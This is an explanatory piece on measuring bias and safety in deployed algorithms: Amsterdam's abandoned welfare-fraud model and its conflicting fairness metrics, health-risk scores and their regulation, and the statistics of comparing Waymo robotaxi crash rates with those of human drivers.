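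Regulators responded to the study quickly, but few of their rules address what a model is trained to predict. In October 2019, New York's health and financial regulators told UnitedHealth to show that Impact Pro did not discriminate or stop using it. In July 2024, the state's financial regulator told insurers to test AI systems for unfair discrimination. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* describes that guidance as covering underwriting and pricing, which would leave out scores that select patients for extra care.

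*Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024), a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, bans discrimination through such tools. The law firm Manatt, in *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, lists risk assessment tools among those covered. In June 2026, after a court struck down the wider rule's provisions on gender identity, the US Department of Health and Human Services confirmed it would keep enforcing the protections against racial discrimination.

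The rule also requires health organisations to look for tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. This duty would probably apply to Impact Pro, which used age and sex. However, the duty depends on a tool's inputs, and the fault in Impact Pro was that it predicted cost. A cost-based score without any of the listed inputs would still fall under the general ban, but no one would have a specific duty to look for it.

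California has gone furthest by choosing new prediction targets itself. From 1 January 2027, Medi-Cal managed care plans must use the state's risk tiers to prioritise outreach, according to DHCS's *About RSST*. Medi-Cal is the state's public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and these plans cover more than 90% of its members. The state's models for adults and children predict serious physical and mental health events, social problems, and failure to use recommended care. Predicting who will miss recommended care could help find patients like Ben, whose low spending makes them look healthier than they are.

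The state limits its high-risk tier to about 10% of members. In tests on past data, that tier included 23% of the adults who later had one of the predicted outcomes, and about 57% of the adults in the tier had one. DHCS's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) reports that the chosen thresholds met its equity standard in all but one subgroup of adults and all but one subgroup of children.

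California's models rely entirely on insurance claims and eligibility records, and the state tested them against the same kind of data. If nobody has diagnosed a patient's diabetes, it will appear neither in the models' inputs nor in the outcomes used to test the models. Obermeyer and Powers's team avoided this weakness by using laboratory results. California's plans can keep their existing tools, including any that predict cost, because the state designed its tiers to supplement them.

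## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2019 Amsterdam began work on Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigators to examine. The city chose a definition of fairness, tested the model against it and corrected the bias it found. When the city tried the corrected model on live applications, a new bias appeared in the opposite direction. The city abandoned the project in November 2023.

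Outsiders know an unusual amount about Smart Check because the city gave journalists its code and documents. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the technical findings of a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the overall pattern was the same.

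### What the city wanted

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. In a national scandal over childcare benefits, the government had used an algorithm to look for fraud and falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents. The scandal led the cabinet to resign in 2021.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city's model, Smart Check, was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.

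Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the stated aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who is overpaid has to return the excess. One city document projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The model used 15 inputs, including applicants' assets, their earlier benefits and the number of addresses they had on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and the city tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that can reveal ethnicity. The developers chose a type of model that lets staff see how each input affected a score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to the investigations department. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the city's public Algorithm Register describes a procedure in which one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating,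 a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy" rather than predicting fraud directly. It learned this from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that staff had applied the label subjectively. Like medical spending in the health-need score, the label was a proxy that reflected how an institution had treated people.

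### Choosing a definition of fairness

Lighthouse Reports compared applicants with and without Dutch nationality on four measures, using results from the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate: share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share: share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
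| False positive rate: share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The false discovery rate (100% minus precision) was worse for Dutch applicants, while the other three measures were worse for non-Dutch applicants. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged based on the false positive share, but 70% more likely based on the false positive rate.

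The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that metric gave too much weight to the model's efficiency and too little to its effect on vulnerable groups.

This was a sensible reason, but a weakness of the chosen measure is that it divides the number of wrongly flagged people by everyone in the group, including those who did need investigating. The percentages in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones counted as investigation-worthy. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, the groups would have been equal by the city's definition, but the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones. The EU AI Act's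 duty to report accuracy by group would not resolve this, because a provider could report any of these measures.

### The first test and the correction

In May 2022 the city ran the first version of the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

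The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which let it compare the model's errors with theirs. Few organisations can make this comparison before launching a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled worth investigating. The developers could count each Western case worth investigating as 1.25 cases and each other Western case as 0.83, then swap these weights for non-Western applicants. Both groups would then have a weighted rate of 50%, so inputs that merely hint at nationality would be of little use to the model. The city adjusted its actual weights in the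 same directions.

Reweighting almost eliminated the gap in the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. So did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, and the model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often. The city had corrected only for nationality, and a spokesperson later said that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

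Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot ended, the Algorithm Register entry stated that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### Why fairness measures conflict

The wider gap in false discovery rates was not a programming mistake. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when two groups have different base rates, an imperfect model cannot give them equal precision, sensitivity and false positive rates all at once.

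The proof needs only the table of errors. Let *p* be a group's base rate, PPV the precision and TPR the sensitivity. In a group of *N* people, the model correctly flags TPR × *p* × *N*. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false ones. Dividing the false flags by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who should not be flagged gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

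If precision and sensitivity are the same in both groups, only the first term can differ. It equals 1/9 for a group with a base rate of 10% and 1/4 for a group with a base rate of 20%. Unless the model makes no false accusations, the second group's false positive rate must therefore be 2.25 times the first group's, however good the model is.

Take 1,000 people in each group. In group A, where the base rate is 10%, the model has a sensitivity of 60% and a precision of 50%. The remaining rows show what can happen in group B, where the base rate is 20%, depending on what the developer makes equal to group A:

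| | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Sensitivity | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 60 | 60% | 50% | 6.7% |
| B: equal sensitivity and precision | 120 | 120 | 60% | 50% | 15% |
| B: equal precision and false positive rate | 53 | 53 | 27% | 50% | 6.7% |
| B: equal sensitivity and false positive rate | 120 | 53 | 60% | 69% | 6.7% |
| B: equal sensitivity and false positive share | 120 | 60 | 60% | 67% | 7.5% |

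The last row uses Amsterdam's definition. Sixty people in each group are wrongly flagged, but two-thirds of the flags in group B are correct, compared with half in group A.

Chouldechova considers unequal precision the best compromise in at least some cases. Her example was COMPAS, a US score for predicting reoffending, in data where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended. ProPublica had called the score biased because its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that its precision was about equal for both groups. Both statements were true. Because the two groups reoffended at different rates, equal precision made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

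Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for calibrated probabilities. They asked for calibration within each group, the same average score for true cases in both groups, and the same average score for other cases in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If true cases average *x* and other cases average *y*, then:

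*p* = *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*, so *p*/(1 − *p*) = *y*/(1 − *x*)

Two groups with the same *x* and *y* must therefore have the same base rate, unless prediction is perfect, with *x* equal to 1 and *y* equal to 0. The argument does not depend on a computer producing the scores, so it applies equally to caseworkers. Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that without calibration, the same score can mean a higher risk in one group than in the other, which gives officials a reason to treat people with equal scores differently.

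The proofs rule out equality on all the measures at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports compares the conflict to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing one bias always increases another, but the proofs don't show that. They also take the recorded base rates as given, and in Amsterdam those rates came from past investigations.

### The live pilot

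The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the reweighted model in a 2023 pilot. The Algorithm Register dates the pilot to April through July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it to June through August.

Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The published accounts give the pilot's bias as ratios, without the number of people wrongly flagged in each group. The model also failed at its main task, as the number of investigations rose while the share that found a problem was nearly the same as the caseworkers'.

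Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center story instead describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model.

### Why the bias changed direction

Chance may explain part of the reversal. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women. Women would be wrongly flagged about 22% more often, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.93 to 1.62, so the true difference could be zero. If the model wrongly flagged twice as many people of each sex, the interval would be about 1.02 to 1.47, which barely excludes equal rates. Comparisons between smaller groups would be even less certain.

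The population had also changed. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the wider population. A threshold that works for the training cases can be far too low for the wider population. If half of all cases are worth investigating, a calibrated score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or 1.27. If only 7% are, and the cases are otherwise similar, multiplying those odds by 0.07 ÷ 0.93 lowers them to about 0.1, a probability of 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance of needing investigation, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94.

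Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was probably too low, which it considers easy to fix. It finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. A correction fitted to past investigations may be too strong or too weak for ordinary applicants, and raising the threshold would not necessarily correct that.

The labels themselves are the deepest problem, because they exist only for people whom somebody had already decided to investigate. In an invented example, 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people apply, and 50 applications in each group contain serious errors. Caseworkers are quicker to suspect the Dutch applicants:

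| | Applications with errors | Investigated | Errors found | Share of investigations finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 50 of 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Non-Dutch | 50 of 1,000 | 60 | 36 | 60% |

A model trained on these 160 investigations would learn to associate characteristics common among non-Dutch applicants with errors, although the two groups make errors equally often. Caseworkers who were too suspicious of Dutch applicants would therefore have produced a model that was too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants. This may have happened in Amsterdam, where the caseworkers and the first model were biased in opposite directions, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

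A model can also reproduce bias in the records it learns from. Sennay Ghebreab, an AI researcher at the University of Amsterdam whose group the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had wrongly judged one ethnic group more often, the model could learn that this group commits more fraud. Chouldechova notes a similar weakness in the reoffending records used to test COMPAS, because US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. A fairness test cannot reveal the error in either case if it uses the same records as the model.

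### Who objected and why the city stopped

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. Council members persuaded the staff to use fewer inputs and drop age, but still thought the experiment threatened citizens' fundamental rights. In March 2022, before the first test, the council called on the city to end the experiment. It also argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

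*Slimme Check* (2024), an item on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, later credited the council with "valuable input". The council did contribute usefully to the changes to the inputs, but its main advice was to stop.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, objected to both the model's purpose and the attempt to correct its bias. He argued that reweighting by nationality might help migrants on average while the model still treated migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, unfairly. Each further division leaves fewer people in each group, which makes bias harder to detect. If 3% of the 1,600 applications in a pilot were fraudulent, there would be only 48 fraudulent applications to divide among all the groups.

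The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, when the pilot was about to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was informed rather than asked.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown such bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing but conceded that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

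### Whether better measures would have been enough

On one reading, the city dropped Smart Check too soon. The threshold was wrong, the pilot was small and the training data came from the wrong population, but developers know how to improve all three. Stopping also meant returning to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials.

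A longer pilot would have helped with some questions. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, detecting the difference reliably would take about 3,200 applicants of each sex, or 6,400 in all, according to the sample-size formula from the Swedish breast screening trial. At the pilot's pace, 12 months would have brought in roughly 4,800 to 6,400 applicants. That might have been enough to compare men with women, but not to examine the small overlapping groups that worried de Zwart. More applications labelled in the same way would not have corrected the labels.

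On the other reading, no measurement could have settled whether the city should score claimants at all. De Zwart questions whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. IJmker regards how to define bias and when profiling is acceptable as political questions that a checklist cannot settle. Dutch law offers some support for keeping these questions separate from a model's accuracy. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) recounts that in 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, because it breached the right to private life.

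This second reading is stronger on the question of legitimacy, because equal error rates can show that a burden falls evenly but not that it is justified. The Participation Council's objection would have stood even if the pilot had found no difference between groups. Measurement is still relevant to that objection, since whether screening is proportionate depends partly on how many applications are fraudulent and how many people the city investigates needlessly.

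Without scoring, the city would still have to choose whom to investigate, unless it investigated everyone or nobody. Caseworkers who make that choice also rely on suspicion. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which avoided selection but intruded on far more people. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates wanted the city to focus on rising living costs and the paperwork required of claimants. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but do not apply.

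### What the city did next

The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, and in March 2025 Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, ruled out using AI to evaluate applicants again. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Independent evidence from elsewhere is scarce. *Applied and Filtered*, which audits a public employment system using five years of real decisions, notes that few outsiders have evaluated such systems in use.

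The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The city government reported that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly, but its notice does not mention Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The published rules for a successor bar people whose membership of the old council had ended (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

The city has also proposed a better way to measure its caseworkers' bias. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, concedes that the city cannot prevent bias, because everyone has it. It announces a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias plays a role. Random checks would produce results for people whom nobody had suspected, which Smart Check's training data lacked. They would also burden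 many people who had done nothing wrong. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, checking 1,000 at random would uncover about 30 fraudulent applications and subject about 970 other applicants to scrutiny.

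## Robotaxi crash rates and rare deaths

Amsterdam could not count the errors in applications that nobody had investigated. Car crashes are easier to observe because they leave damage, injuries and usually written records. Yet researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, are safer than human drivers. Their conclusions depend largely on which crashes they count and which drivers they compare robotaxis with. Deaths matter most, but they are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles of driving are not enough to show whether robotaxis have a lower death rate.

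Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. US operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, but they don't have to report how far their cars drive. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company published the mileage they needed.

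### Miles per disengagement

Companies first tested self-driving cars with a safety driver, who sat at the wheel ready to take over. A disengagement is an occasion when that driver takes control or the software hands it back. California required companies to report their disengagements every year, and journalists often used miles per disengagement to rank the companies. These are three of the figures that companies filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles for 2019:

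| | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 |
| Waymo | 1.45 million | 110 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 12,221 |

Baidu, a Chinese search company, drove more miles per disengagement than Waymo, but less than a tenth as many miles in total. Baidu had only six disengagements, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, which is too wide to tell whose cars were better.

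More miles would not have fixed the measure. The state wanted companies to report takeovers prompted by a technical failure or a safety concern, but each company had to judge which ones qualified. A company that tested on quiet suburban roads would also need fewer takeovers than one that tested in central San Francisco. The measure also rewarded risky behaviour, because a cautious safety driver who takes over early prevents crashes but makes the company look worse. A company could improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer, without improving the software, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

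In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) also warn against basing safety claims on a falling disengagement rate. A takeover shows that someone was worried, but it can't establish for certain what the car would have done without it.

Stating a rate as miles per event can also confuse readers. Waymo's safety page gives an example from a checklist for researchers. One system travels 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another travels 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer. Stating the rates as crashes per million miles would make this difference obvious.

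Once companies removed the safety driver from the cars that carry the public, there was nobody in the car to take over, so researchers had to count crashes instead of takeovers.

### Which crashes to count

In the United States, human drivers fail to tell the police about roughly half of all crashes and a third of those that injure someone. Until June 2025, by contrast, NHTSA required robotaxi companies to report almost any physical contact, so one company reported a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Comparing all these reports with police records would make even a safe robotaxi look dangerous.

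Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, tried to remove this mismatch. They began with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 separate incidents. They then dropped cases that happened off public roads, occurred while a human was driving or were not crashes, which left 736 crashes involving vehicles from several companies.

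The researchers read the written account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the robotaxi's sensors. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups, which together made up 22% of the total. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a driver, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding motorways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower. The researchers' published counts also show how far this result depends on the counting rule:

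| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those left after cleaning the data | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Without the filter, Waymo would have looked nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers. The filter relies on personal judgement, which Teoh and colleagues describe as perhaps their main limitation. But the two rates would be equal only if they had misjudged 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes they set aside, which seems unlikely. They also found signs of police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases and only 16% of the "no" cases, which suggests their judgements were reasonable.

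The results varied by city:

| | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on only two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, or from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) repeats the Austin figure and warns that the sample is small.

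The gap is smaller in San Francisco because Waymo drove mostly in the dense city, while the human figures covered a wider region that includes Oakland. The human rate there may also be too low because, according to Waymo's data notes (2025), California police records systematically miss crashes that damage only property. Arizona police record crashes with as little as $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, which raises the human rate in Phoenix.

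Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars only 40% less often, a reduction that chance could explain. A robotaxi can avoid most of the crashes it would cause, but it has less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes, partly because the Waymo cars were often empty. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could get hurt. Airbag deployment is a useful check because Waymo says its cars deploy airbags whether or not anyone is on board.

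### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison and updates it regularly. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reports these differences from human drivers on ordinary streets in the same cities:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
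| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The first row implies three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The exact 95% interval for that count corresponds to a true reduction of about 85% to 99%, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The count could rise because Waymo adds a crash to this category only after a police report confirms the severity of the injuries.

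These figures come from Waymo itself, but outsiders can check much of the work. Waymo releases its mileage and the identification number of every crash in the federal database, and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. The part most open to disagreement is the human benchmark, which Waymo adjusts in two ways.

Waymo first assumes that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes and raises the human rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This raises the benchmark too, because busy districts have more crashes per mile, but it is a reasonable correction for a service that works mostly in them.

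Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. The two analyses also count Waymo's own injury crashes differently. Waymo's analysis still implies that its cars have 90% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and Teoh and colleagues' analysis implies 76% fewer, so the large reduction does not depend on Waymo's adjustments.

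Robotaxi and human crash rates have to be compared in the same unit. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Robotaxi companies count their own vehicles that crash, so the fair comparison is with human-driven vehicles that crash. Waymo's national benchmark for human drivers is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, or 1.9 crashes. A researcher who used the second figure would make robotaxis look about 1.7 times as bad relative to human drivers.

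### Taxi drivers as the comparator

In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers instead of with all drivers, and got a very different result. Waymo was seeking permission to operate in the city at the time. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* reported that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was one and a half times that of these drivers. Waymo's rate of all injury crashes was 67% lower than theirs.

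Professional drivers were a sensible comparison because robotaxis would mostly replace them. They may be safer than the public at large, which includes drunk and speeding drivers whom a robotaxi service might never take off the road. A city deciding whether to license robotaxis therefore needs to know how they compare with taxis.

Waymo compares itself with all drivers to learn how its cars change the existing level of road safety. A comparison with taxi drivers would also be legitimate, but it would answer a different question. Waymo says that no public data on taxi crashes and mileage cover a wide enough range of outcomes to make that comparison in full.

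The serious-crash result had other problems. City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, set out several of them in an opinion article. The first was the small number of events:

| | Crashes with death or serious injury | Miles | Per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, all cities | 3 | 220 million | 0.014 | 0.003 to 0.040 |
| New York for-hire vehicles | 16 | 1.75 billion | 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.015 |

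The ratio of the two rates is 1.5, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.3 to 5.2. Waymo's true rate could have been 70% lower than the for-hire fleet's or five times as high. The original report acknowledged that the data could not rule out comparable rates, but its headline finding gave a different impression.

One of Waymo's three crashes shows how much a single event can affect its crash rate. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes an empty Waymo waiting at a red light in San Francisco in January 2025. A human driving a Tesla at 98 miles per hour hit the line of stopped cars and killed someone in another vehicle, which then bumped the Waymo. Without that crash, Waymo's rate would have equaled the for-hire fleet's.

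The cities also differed. New York has lower speed limits than many places, so crashes there tend to be less severe, and none of Waymo's three crashes happened there. In *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, Nessen (2026) quotes a Waymo spokesperson warning against extrapolating the company's safety performance from one place to another. By the same reasoning, Waymo's good record in Phoenix does not show that it would do as well in New York.

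The most damaging problem was that the researchers defined serious injury differently for the whole city and for the for-hire fleet. The city's figure used a broad definition that included fractures and concussions, while the fleet's included only injuries that threatened life or were likely to cause long-term impairment. City Journal spotted the mismatch in the totals. The whole city had about 13 crashes with a death or serious injury for every fatal crash, but 15 of the fleet's 16 such crashes were fatal, which would mean that taxi drivers hardly ever seriously injured anyone without killing someone.

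City Journal then assumed that the for-hire fleet had the same ratio as the whole city. That gave about 190 serious crashes instead of 16, and made Waymo's rate about an eighth of the fleet's. The assumption was rough, but the researchers' own correction changed the result in the same direction.

By 7 August, an editor's note on Nessen's article reported that the researchers had retracted the safety analysis, citing "data discrepancies" and differences in the city agencies' definitions. According to the revised results in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026), Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles and 87% fewer crashes causing death or serious injury. If Waymo's own rate stayed the same, the 87% figure implies about 180 serious crashes in the for-hire fleet, close to City Journal's estimate.

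The choice of comparison group still makes some difference after the correction. Waymo's injury crash rate is 62% lower than that of New York's for-hire drivers and 82% lower than that of all drivers in the cities where it works. By the original report's counts, Waymo and the for-hire fleet each had 0.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's preliminary record "encouraging", but still recommends that robotaxi companies compare themselves with professional drivers before they get a licence. That recommendation is reasonable, provided the city publishes crash data with consistent definitions.

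Other comparisons would be more demanding. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury insurance claims than for newer cars, which have better safety equipment, and 92% fewer than for all cars. In simulations, it compares its software with an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. Nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so researchers can't yet calculate a crash rate for them. Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer crashes than humans does not by itself make a system safe.

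### The rule of three

Deaths are hard to assess because a long run without any may mean very little. Suppose fatal crashes occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of seeing none in *n* miles is then:

P(no fatal crash) = e^(−λ*n*)

The highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives:

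λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* = 2.996 ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If no events have occurred in *n* miles, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also works for patients, flights or conversations.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 6 per 100 million miles. In the same areas, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, a rate of 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo's results were therefore compatible with a rate almost three times the human one. If Waymo's true rate had equalled the human rate, it would have had a one-in-three chance of recording no fatal crashes.

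eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports more than 39,000 US road deaths in a year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so there are roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A robotaxi fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher.

Kalra and Paddock made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Using the death rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, they got 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. The margin of error on a count of *k* events is roughly 1.96 ÷ √*k* of the total, so a 20% margin requires about 96 deaths, the number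 expected over that distance at the same death rate.

Fleets have grown much faster than that example assumed. Waymo drove about 221 million miles in the 18 months to June 2026, so it now covers RAND's 275 million miles in under two years. But the rule of three applies only while nobody dies. Each fatal crash pushes the target further away:

| Fatal crashes so far | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to get below 2.2 per 100 million |
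|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ *n* | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ *n* | 215 million |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ *n* | 286 million |
| 3 | 7.8 ÷ *n* | 352 million |

The table uses the human rate from the areas where Waymo drives. The national figure of 1.2 isn't comparable because it counts people killed instead of vehicles involved and includes motorways.

### Waymo's two fatal crashes

City Journal counted two fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in about 220 million miles. The first was the San Francisco collision at the red light. In the second, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo that was signalling a turn and yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then struck the motorcyclist, who later died. Neither victim was riding in a Waymo, and nobody blamed the company for either crash.

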